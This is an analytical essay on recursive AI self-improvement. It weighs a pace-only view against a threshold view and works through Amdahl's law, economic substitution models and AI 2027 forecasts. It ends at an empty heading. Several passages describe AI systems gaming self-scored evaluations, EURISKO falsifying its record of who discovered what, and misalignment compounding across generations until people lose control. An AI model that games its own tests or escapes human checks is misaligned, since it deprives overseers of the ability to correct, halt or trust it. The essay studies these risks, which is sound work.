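# Does human involvement only set the pace of AI self-improvement?

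## The argument and the view it opposes

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones. For decades it was mostly a thought experiment about a machine that redesigns itself. By 2026 it had become a practical matter, because the companies building the most capable AI systems were handing much of that work to the systems themselves. People still choose problems, judge results and approve changes, and writers on AI disagree about whether these steps do anything besides take time. On the pace-only view, AI is already improving itself, and removing people would make the process faster but change nothing else important. On the threshold view, removing the last effective human role changes what kind of process it is, because people also correct errors and can stop or redirect the work.

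### One cycle of AI development

An AI company improves its models by repeating a cycle. Someone chooses a problem, such as the current model losing track of long documents. Someone proposes a change that might help, such as a different mix of training data. Someone runs an experiment, often on a small model because large training runs are expensive. Someone judges whether the gain is real or the test happened to favour the new version. The team then keeps or rejects the change. The changes it keeps go into a new model, which the company deploys. The company's own researchers are among the first users, so the new model can help with the next cycle. For example, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had internal access to one model, Mythos Preview, before its release.

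Each "someone" can be a person or an AI system. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how their company, Anthropic, divides the work. Claude writes most of the company's code and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment that somebody else has specified. A person supplies the goal but no longer has to supply the method. Both people and Claude propose changes. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them, but in one project Claude-powered agents designed every experiment after people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Both also review code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to the codebase. People still mostly choose the problems and decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Favaro and Clark group these skills under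 "research taste and judgment".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes about the same division of work between people and AI across the industry. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people "still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue".

### The pace-only view

Set out as an argument, the pace-only view has three premises and a conclusion:

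1. The loop already exists. AI systems do part of the work of producing better AI systems, and the better systems then do more of it.
2. The human steps in the loop take time.
3. Those steps contribute nothing that AI systems will not come to supply.
4. Removing them therefore changes the rate of improvement and nothing else of importance.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts (the part of a process that stays slow limits the speed-up of the whole). There is also evidence for the first premise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance as the tentative main cause. The argument depends most on the third premise, and the history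 of that premise explains why people find it natural.

The usual starting point is a passage from 1965 by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Salvaggio (2026) quotes it at the start of *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the current debate. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The third premise is true by definition for Good's machine, because a machine that beats everybody at everything needs no human help. The passage does not consider a long intermediate period in which machines do some of the steps and people do the rest. Good did recognise that machines and people have different strengths. In a line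 reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he gives the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and man the advantage in imagination.

Thomas Woodside wrote about the middle period in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), a July post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post opens with the sentence "Recursive self-improvement is already here." Woodside credited this point to several earlier writers, including Jack Clark and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and contributed a list of examples. The list runs from 2016, when game-playing systems such as AlphaGo improved by playing against themselves and neural networks began to optimise the architecture of other neural networks, to 2022, when networks running on NVIDIA's chips helped design more efficient chips. Examples from the years between include Google's use of machine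 learning to lay out its AI accelerators and GitHub Copilot, a code generator that presumably made some AI engineers faster. A follow-up that December, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), added more examples, including a language model that Google and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on its own written reasoning.

Woodside granted that the listed cases look underwhelming beside the older picture of one system improving itself unaided. They "rely on humans to make them work", and people are slow, which for now holds back a "foom", the community's word for sudden, runaway improvement. Woodside expected people to become less and less involved, and thought the change might feel sudden but would not be unprecedented, because it had already begun. The pace-only view rests on this intuition that full automation is the end point of a gradual process already under way in AI development.

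The list supports a weaker claim than its opening sentence makes. A network that cuts a data centre's electricity bill makes AI cheaper to train, but it does not get better at cutting bills, so several entries show AI helping AI without any loop. One commenter under the post suggested calling the existing kind of self-improvement "subcritical", to leave room for a point at which a unit of effort quickly returns more than a unit, but then noticed that the word presupposes a threshold. Others argued over whether improvement without a runaway counts against theories of sudden takeoff. One side thought it did, at least weakly, because those theories predict less AI-driven progress before takeoff. The other side replied that nobody had expected such modest productivity gains to set off a runaway, so both sides had predicted roughly what they saw. That reply is fair, and it also applies to the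 present dispute, since both the pace-only view and the threshold view predict a loop that runs today with people in it.

The whole argument also can't fairly be attributed to Woodside, who asserted the first two premises but did not address the third. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), a successor list, mentions the warning that such loops could escape human control if scaled up. *AIs accelerating AI research* (Cotra, 2023) likewise adapts Good's passage to the middle period, in which researchers delegate some of their work to existing models, design the next models faster, and so start a feedback loop. This version does not require the researchers to be dispensable.

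Only more recent writers defend the third premise. Favaro and Clark argue that research taste may be one more skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. They add that AI progress comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude is already good at, and that little of it comes from flashes of genius. The analogy is suggestive, but taste is harder to train and test, because anyone can tell within a minute whether an explanation of a joke is right, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good. Favaro and Clark themselves say it is unclear whether today's methods will produce taste.

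If they do, the third premise would hold for everything people contribute to the quality of the output. It still wouldn't cover the ability to halt the process, which depends on a person's position and has little to do with skill. Someone less capable than the AI systems may still be the only one able to stop them. The conclusion follows only if AI systems come to perform every function that people serve in the loop, including this one, and do so in a way that people have reason to trust.

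### The threshold view

Good's sentence about the ultraintelligent machine being "the last invention that man need ever make" has a second half, which Salvaggio's quotation leaves out and an excerpt on the e-book site Bookmate preserves. Good made the claim conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Nothing in the argument about machines designing machines secures that condition. The threshold view starts from the same gap:

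1. People in the loop select what gets built, reject faulty results, and can halt the process or return to an earlier version.
2. They can do this only while somebody with enough understanding and authority holds a step at which it matters.
3. If AI systems take over every such step, the products of the loop become its only judges.
4. A loop without people is therefore a different process, at whatever speed it runs.

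The third step is the contested one here too. A system that both makes the changes and scores them can raise its score without getting better. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, describes an early case in EURISKO, a 1981 program that could alter its own rules and began to falsify its contributions in the record of who had discovered what. In the self-improving systems built since, people have always set the goal and the test from outside. The survey compares this to an exam in which the system can't change the hall or the examiner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. It warns that the process might stall or degenerate rapidly without feedback that scales as fast as the systems do.

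Favaro and Clark describe something similar in the last of their three futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the rare misalignment of today's models (behaviour their developers did not intend) could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. They also allow for a happier version of the third future, in which the models are aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. That possibility is the best reply to the third step, since the judges the loop produces need not be bad ones. But anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell which version has happened, and Favaro and Clark concede that the tools for this may not arrive in time.

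Another objection is that the threshold is hard to find. A commenter under Woodside's post imagined AI's share of the improvements rising from 60 per cent to 90, 98, 99.5 and finally 100. It is unclear why the last half per cent should matter so much more than any earlier half per cent. The answer has to be that share of work is the wrong measure. A person who does half a per cent of the work may have the power to reject the rest. A person who approves every change unread has no such power, so a company could pass the threshold while people still work there. This is why the phrase "last effective human role" includes the word "effective". The AI Security Institute observes that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. The threshold view allows for human influence to decline gradually, as long as something important is lost when that influence ends.

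Not everyone who sees a difference in kind is worried by it. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, calls AI-assisted development "fundamentally different" from self-improvement because people still select the objectives and validate the data from outside the model. He thinks it is unjustified to infer the second from the first. Public debate leans towards alarm. In an Associated Press story, which Fortune ran as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), a physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported the British prime minister's warning that self-improvement could remove humans from the loop, along with a call for urgent international agreement.

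### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Part of the disagreement is about words. Favaro and Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they say no AI system can do this yet. The AI Security Institute reports a similar usage, in which the term means full automation with no need for human intervention, and uses a separate term, "AI R&D automation", for the delegation that happens now. By these definitions, the pace-only view's first premise is false as it stands. Its defenders would have to say that AI-assisted development exists and will turn into self-improvement, which reopens the question of what changes on the way.

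Genewein and colleagues use the term broadly, for any process in which AI facilitates its own research and development and the improved systems then facilitate more. They distinguish three routes: better code and designs, better data that one generation leaves for the next, and better division of labour among many AI agents. "Self" means only that the process refers back to itself. They treat full autonomy as a special case that could bring the most dramatic growth, and they describe weaker loops that include people as "arguably already at play". This definition makes the first premise true almost automatically, but it is true of the weaker loops, which does not by itself support a conclusion about autonomous ones.

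Autonomy is also different from recursion. The Huxiu survey defines recursive self-improvement by whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A system can run unattended for days and produce a series of better versions, yet fail this test because the last version is no better at making improvements than the first. A laboratory full of people would pass if its AI tools made each round of research more productive than the one before. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a proposal by 35 researchers that sorts self-improving AI into five levels instead of applying a pass-or-fail test.

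*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most useful definition for this dispute. It distinguishes three claims: that AI can assist research, that improvements in AI can reinforce that assistance, and that a research process can become autonomous enough to sustain the improvement. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that the improvement loop can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and need not be a single program rewriting its own code. For autonomous improvement, they write that "the degree and location of human involvement must be specified".

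Most definitions leave out where in the process people are involved. Imagine two companies in which AI does 95 per cent of the research work. At one, people spend the remaining 5 per cent choosing problems, and whatever passes the automated tests goes into the next model. At the other, AI systems choose the problems and people decide what goes into the next model. Both companies have the same degree of human involvement and might run at the same speed. If the pace-only view is right, the difference between them matters little. On the threshold view, they have different weaknesses, and an error in the automated tests would get through more easily at the first company.

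### Three questions in place of one

"Does human involvement only set the pace?" runs together three things that can come apart. One is speed itself: how much faster would the loop go without people, and would it merely go faster or keep accelerating? Even a pure change of speed can have consequences that the word "only" hides. Sienicki and Sienicki compare two intervals, the typical time between consequential changes in AI capability reaching deployment (τ_AI) and the time it takes to assess such a change and respond adequately (τ_response). When

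τ_AI < τ_response

new changes arrive before people have dealt with the old ones. If a change arrives every four weeks and a proper response takes ten, two more have arrived before the first response is complete. They are careful to add that this alone does not make the safeguards inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a company can delay deployment. Still, somebody could accept that human steps affect nothing except speed and have good reason to keep them.

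Human involvement could also affect what gets built. Two loops of equal speed could produce different systems if people choose different problems than an AI system would, or reject results that an automated test would pass. We can test the third premise of the pace-only view by comparing people's choices and verdicts with those of AI systems to see how often they differ and who is right when they do.

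Last, human involvement may affect whether mistakes can be undone. A faulty model is easy to withdraw if it has only answered questions. But if it wrote the training data and tests for its successor, and that model did the same for the next, it has left faults in places where people may not think to look. Going back then means finding the generation in which the trouble began and giving up everything built since. Even people who are poor judges of research could still matter here, if they keep the older versions and the authority to return to them.

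## How partial automation is modelled when human steps are the bottleneck

Amdahl's law is the simplest way to work out how much human steps slow a project. Engineers use it to predict how much faster a computer program will run when only part of it speeds up, and the same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose a project took people 100 days. AI systems then take over tasks that accounted for 90 of those days and do them 100 times faster. Those tasks now take 0.9 days, the remaining human tasks still take 10, and the project finishes in 10.9 days, about 9.2 times faster.

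In general, let f be the automation fraction, the share of the work that AI systems do, measured by the time it took before automation. Let s be the factor by which they speed that part up. People still need a share 1 − f of the original time and the AI systems need f/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For a 100-day project and s = 100, the formula gives these results:

| Automation fraction f | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI took no time |
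|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | no limit |

The speed-up rises steeply as f approaches 1, but without a jump. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, going from 99 per cent to full automation about doubles the speed, and going from 99.9 per cent adds only about a tenth. The exact gain from automating whatever people still do is s(1 − f) + f, which grows with s. At f = 0.99, it is about 101 if AI works 10,000 times as fast as people. So the last human task makes a big difference to speed only if it delays very fast machines. An infinite jump appears only in the last column, where AI takes no time at all, which is unrealistic because experiments take time to run.

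The table also shows why the definition of f refers to the time before automation. At f = 0.99, people do 1 per cent of the original work, but their steps take up half the automated project's time. An employee could truthfully report either that AI does nearly everything or that people account for half the schedule.

### Moving people, skipping tasks and choosing better experiments

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks and a fixed number of people on each, but companies can change both. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa models a company that moves its staff to whatever AI can't yet do. If AI does half of the tasks, the same L people share the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much labour. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, each remaining task gets L/(1 − f), so 99 per cent automation gives a labour uplift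 of 100. Amdahl's law gives the same number for infinitely fast AI, but in Kwa's model the human tasks speed up because more people work on them. This only works for tasks that people can divide, so ten people can set up ten experiments at once but can't interpret a single result ten times as fast.

Labour uplift is also larger than the gain in research output, because research needs computing power too. In the same model, output is proportional to

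(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where C is computing power. The exponents are elasticities: α is the percentage change in output from a one per cent change in labour, and ζ is the same for computing power. Kwa's assumptions put α between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. With computing power fixed, a hundredfold labour uplift would then multiply research output by only about 1.6 to 5. The human bottleneck has almost gone in this example, but a shortage of computing power has taken its place.

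A company can also drop or replace a task that needs people. If collecting data from people takes too long, for example, it can try training on AI-generated data. AI systems may also choose experiments better than people do, and progress depends on both the number of experiments and how informative each one is. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI that is superhuman at selecting experiments but does not speed up their implementation. If implementation took half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 2. But if the company ran twice as many experiments and each was three times as informative, it could make progress up to six times as fast.

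### Complements, substitutes and the last human task

Economists have a general formula for how far plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Let x_h be the amount of work on human tasks and x_a the amount of work on AI tasks, with weights w_h and w_a that add up to 1. Output is

Y = (w_h × x_h^ρ + w_a × x_a^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is the constant elasticity of substitution function. The elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other, and it stays the same whatever the mix. ρ can't exceed 1, and lower values make replacement harder. An example shows how much ρ matters. Both kinds of task have equal weight and start at 1, so output is also 1. AI work then increases a thousandfold while human work stays the same.

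| ρ | Relation between the inputs | Output with 1,000 times the AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 500.5 | no limit |
| approaching 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 31.6 | no limit |
| −1 | Complements | 2.0 | 2 |
| −2 | Stronger complements | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| approaching −∞ | Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 |

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, a company can ignore the last human task, because more work elsewhere makes up for it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output can grow without limit while a person still does one of the tasks, but it falls to zero if that task isn't done. With complements, human work caps output, and beyond a certain point a company can go faster only by speeding up or automating the human task. Automating the last human task therefore gains the most speed in this case. A company also most needs a good replacement here before it drops the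 task, because output again falls to zero if the task isn't done.

The economist Benjamin Jones points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1. METR's model gets the same 1/(1 − f) from fixed proportions because it lets people move between tasks. It uses Cobb-Douglas between labour and computing power. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more complex forecast from the group behind *Takeoff Forecast*, uses a ρ of about −2 between tasks and −0.15 between labour and computing power. Lifland told Kwa that Cobb-Douglas is implausible between labour and computing power because infinite computing power would give infinite progress with the same staff. Kwa finds that result less absurd than it sounds. The choice has little effect on the forecast because the ratio of labour to computing power changes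 only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* accompanied AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the effect of automation with a progress multiplier, which is the number of months a company would need without AI help to make the progress it makes in one month with it. The multiplier covers progress in algorithms but not growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four milestones.

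| Milestone | What the AI systems can do | Research work left to people | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder at 30 times the speed, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | None | 25 |
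| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | None | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best human professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task | None | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research as a whole only about 5 times faster, because waiting for experiments and discussing results would hardly speed up (an example of Amdahl's law). To estimate the overall speed-up, they ask what a company could do if coding took almost no time. It could give all its computing power to one project for a while (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They also apply a factor of 0.8 to 1 because the AI coders would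 be copies of each other and might share blind spots. Together these factors give about 5.8, but Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it a guess.

The estimate for the superhuman AI researcher starts with a company whose whole staff works 30 times as fast. Each person then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking, which informal surveys of researchers suggest would cut the gain from 30 to about 7. Having thirty times as many workers would multiply this by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by another 2.5. A loss of variety offsets some of this, leaving about 26. A second method, which listed every possible speed-up and combined them, gave 417, but this was rejected because it felt too high. The final figure of 25 is therefore a judgement between methods whose results differ by a factor of 16.

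People's last research role disappears somewhere between a 5-fold and a 25-fold speedup. That fivefold increase combines the effect of people leaving the process with the effect of AI systems as good as the best of them taking over at 30 times the speed, so it does not measure the gain from full automation alone. The simulation also fills in the values between milestones along a smooth exponential curve, so it could not have shown a jump at the moment people leave, even if there were one.

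The AI Futures Project has since revised these estimates. In its newer model, it calls the multiplier "AI R&D uplift", treats computing power for experiments as a separate input and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The newer model also gives smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated, which is largely why its median date for that milestone is three to five years later than the earlier model's.

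### Newman's objection

Steve Newman objects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that multipliers in the hundreds or thousands are possible only if AI speeds up almost every detail of the work. AI development includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, some of which will be harder to automate than others. Newman accepts that better experiments can make up for slow implementation when progress is the product of experiment quality and implementation speed, but he argues that real research has many more parts and that progress isn't the product of all of them. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can carry them out.

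In the comments, Newman imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the workload, and that AI is superhuman at 190 of them but little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast. If all 200 activities were the same size, the ten would make up 5 per cent and the limit would be 20 times, below the multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher.

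The main reply is that AI 2027's milestones rule this case out by definition. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researchers do, including whatever would otherwise hold up the work. Even if it is no better than people at the ten awkward activities, it does them 30 times as fast, which raises Newman's cap from 100 to 3,000. Another comment compares AI research with pure mathematics, which also involves many activities. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, it is hard to see which activity would hold them back. Any limit on AI research would then have to come from something other than skill, most likely computing power. Even that limit might be weak, because much better taste and flawless implementation could make the same computing power over 100 times as useful for experiments.

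Newman answered that speed and numbers don't help when the quality of the work is too low, so people would still have to choose the experiments if the alternative were "an army of very fast poor-experiment-choosers". But Newman had misread how broad a range of skills the term superhuman AI researcher covers, and agreed that the disagreement was mostly about how long it would take to reach that level. In a follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman still had trouble accepting the very high speed-ups but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition.

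Both sides are right about different stages. Amdahl's law limits progress as long as people do some of the work because AI can't do it well, and this limit disappears once AI can do all of it. The pace-only view holds that AI will reach that point, but defining a milestone to include full automation isn't evidence that AI will achieve it. Some human steps also have little to do with research skill. One commenter under Newman's post listed physical jobs, such as replacing failed chips and cables during a training run.

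Whether AI ever takes over the last human task is also an assumption built into the forecasting models. In METR's model, f approaches 1 but never reaches it, a deliberately cautious choice by Kwa. In the AI Futures Project's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100 per cent, so it reaches 100 at some finite level of capability. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defends this choice on the grounds that a curve levelling off at exactly 100 would leave some important coding tasks to people for ever, which the forecasters find unrealistic. They expect full automation of coding when the coding speed-up reaches roughly 20- to 32-fold.

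Progress is still fast under the more cautious assumption. Most of METR's simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035, helped by growth in computing power, with people still doing a small share of the work. So a company could get most of the speed people associate with full automation without removing the last human step.

### Three imaginary companies

All of these multipliers depend on how much faster research goes when a company gets far more labour but no more computing power. No company has tried this on anything like this scale. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) examines the reverse case, how much slower research would go with far less labour. It compares three companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100s, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip.

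| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

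NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that think 50 times as fast, and SlowCorp has its labour cut by a similar factor. SlowCorp would surely achieve much less than NormalCorp, and the post's guess is that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. If a cut in labour does this much harm, an increase of similar size should help about as much. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and the post's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would achieve far less but AutomatedCorp would gain little needs to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

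One possible explanation is that companies adapt to the resources they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and a commenter asks what anybody would do with them. Current research practices suit NormalCorp's 2,500 chips per researcher, and the largest training runs take longer than the one week SlowCorp has. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have developed shorter, more parallel training runs and automated much more of its testing. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from the suddenness of the change, and that part isn't evidence about AutomatedCorp's advantage. The commenter tried to imagine a properly adapted SlowCorp but had no intuition about how it would perform.

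The post addresses a related objection, that AI companies may have found a good balance between staff and chips, so any large departure from it would be wasteful. It gives the example of a wheat farm, which grows much less if it loses nearly all its water but hardly any more if it has 100 times the water it needs. Against this objection, the post argues that the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and the added power was still useful. Commenters answered that the field had years to adapt and that the scarce resource may be experiments near the size of the largest models. Thousands of tests on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, might never have led to today's reasoning models, because a model that small couldn't have learned to reason in any setting. AutomatedCorp could respond by aiming for smaller models from the start and giving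 up some of the benefit of scale.

AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagree about how far many small experiments can replace large ones. Some new algorithms work only at large scale. If small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would spend much of their 50 years waiting for the same few large runs.

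### Very capable AI in an economic model

Jones models how much faster research goes per dollar when AI improves, in any field from drug design to software. The speedup depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The model uses the same substitution function as above and lets a laboratory move its budget between people and machines. In the main example, ρ is −1 and machines account for a third of spending and half of the tasks.

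| Change | Resulting rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they do now | 2.25 times |
| Only half of the machine tasks improve in this way | 1.44 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

Moving the budget accounts for part of the 2.25-fold speedup. If the laboratory kept its spending as it was, infinitely productive machines would make progress 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law implies when two thirds of the process stays the same. But the machines now need almost no money, so the laboratory can spend 50% more on human tasks, which adds another factor of 1.5 and brings the total to 2.25. Even so, infinite intelligence at a minority of tasks speeds up progress much less than decent ability at nearly all of them. To make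 progress ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of the tasks humans still do, however good it is at the tasks it already does.

Jones also considers what happens when machines take over every task but get no better than they are now. In the main example, progress is then 2.25 times as fast. If the machines are only just good enough to be worth using, progress doesn't speed up, because the laboratory has replaced people with machines that cost as much for the same output. In this model, the speedup comes from how much better or cheaper the machines are than the people they replace, not from removing people in itself.

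The model's rate of progress doesn't jump at full automation either, as long as machines' productivity stays finite. If machines become 100 times as productive, the formula gives progress about 59 times as fast when AI takes over 90 per cent of the human tasks, 188 times at 99 per cent and 225 times at 100 per cent.

Jones's evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the parameter for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But that study measured what happens when the people in a team vary, and the result may not carry over to machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do a large statistical calculation in a minute that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

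AI research fits the main example only loosely. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but fields that rely on physical experiments much less. AI research is mostly software, but it also depends on experiments that occupy expensive chips for weeks. Jones takes the labour share of two thirds from figures for research spending in general. METR assumes that labour accounts for only 12 to 35 per cent of the combined returns to labour and computing power in AI research. If METR is right, human work is a smaller part of the bottleneck in AI research than in other fields, and chip time is a larger part.

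### People as a quantity of time or labour

Amdahl's law represents a human step as a number of days, METR's model as a share of L, and Jones's model as a task with a wage and a level of productivity. If AI does the same task faster or more cheaply, output goes up. None has a variable for whether a person would have rejected a result that an AI system accepts, or for whether anyone can stop the process. The pace-only view's account of human steps is built into all three models, so no choice of f, s or ρ can test it.

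Some of these models do account for errors, but only to a limited extent. In Jones's model, a complete failure at one task brings the whole output to zero whenever ρ is zero or below. Jones expects laboratories to respond by adding verification tasks, done by people or AI systems, and thinks that AI systems able to check themselves could reduce the need for costly human verification. But this covers only failures that somebody notices, so a false result that passes every check still counts as progress. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster who signs as Brendan suspects that "epistemics and alignment" will become the bottleneck for automated coding, because AI systems may get better at narrow technical work faster than they become reliable judges of it. The update's model has no separate input for this.

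Kokotajlo and Lifland come closest to estimating the effect of losing human judgement. While people still direct the superhuman coders, the penalty for a workforce of near-identical copies is a factor of 0.8 to 1, partly because the AI systems can still ask people for a fresh view. For superhuman AI researchers, who work without people, one of their estimates is 0.25 to 0.95, so a lack of variety could reduce the company's speed by up to three quarters. The penalty covers only this slowdown, but a blind spot shared by every copy could also lead the company to accept a flawed result and build its next model on it. That model would still be counted as an advance in the progress multiplier.

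## Whether removing the last human step changes the growth itself

If each AI system helps to build the next one faster, the AI part of each research cycle keeps shrinking while the human part stays the same length. A human step that takes a tenth of one cycle may therefore take up most of a later one. Over enough cycles, removing people could change the shape of the growth curve as well as its steepness.

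### Cycles that get shorter

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Each generation of AI needs 1 month of human work. The AI work takes 9 months at first, and each generation does it in half the time of the one before.

| Generation | Cycle with people (months) | Total so far | Cycle without people (months) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
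| 3 | 3.25 | 18.75 | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 22.4 | 0.56 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 27.98 | 0.02 | 17.98 |
| Later generations | approaches 1 | no limit | approaches 0 | approaches 18 |

Removing people shortens the first cycle from ten months to nine. By the tenth generation, a cycle takes about a month with people and about half a day without them. Every further generation takes at least another month with people, but without them all the cycles add up to 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 months, so any number of generations fits into that time. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability with people ends up doubling about once a month, which is fast exponential growth. Without people, it would reach infinity at month 18, which mathematicians call singular growth. Only the month of human work per cycle prevents that here.

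In reality, something other than human work always takes time. If each cycle also includes a half-month that nobody can remove, such as a training run, the shortest possible cycle is 1.5 months with people and 0.5 months without them. Growth eventually becomes exponential either way, and removing people makes it three times as fast. The view that people only set the pace is right in this case, but a threefold change of pace has a large effect. At one doubling per cycle, a year brings 8 doublings with people, a 256-fold gain, and 24 doublings without them, a gain of about 17 million times.

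So the human step decides what kind of growth occurs only if no other step has a minimum length. That isn't the case at the moment, because training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, an overview whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. With three months in place of the half-month, removing people would cut the shortest cycle from 4 months to 3, a one-third gain in speed. Companies can partly avoid long training runs by improving an existing model repeatedly or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how far this can go.

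Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't be singular unless the generation time, the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Ord thinks it particularly likely that the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero. Growth would then speed up as AI took over more of the work and settle into "a machine-speed exponential", until capability reached a limit. Growth can also fall between exponential and singular. If the nth cycle took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the cycles would shrink towards zero but their total length would have no limit, so growth would be faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

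People could also stay in the loop without setting a minimum cycle time. If their month of work halved with each cycle, along with the AI's nine months, the cycles would take 10, 5, 2.5 months and so on, and even an unlimited number of them would fit into 20 months. But people would have less than an hour and a half for their part of the tenth generation, so a human check that allowed unlimited acceleration would soon become a formality.

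### Two feedback loops

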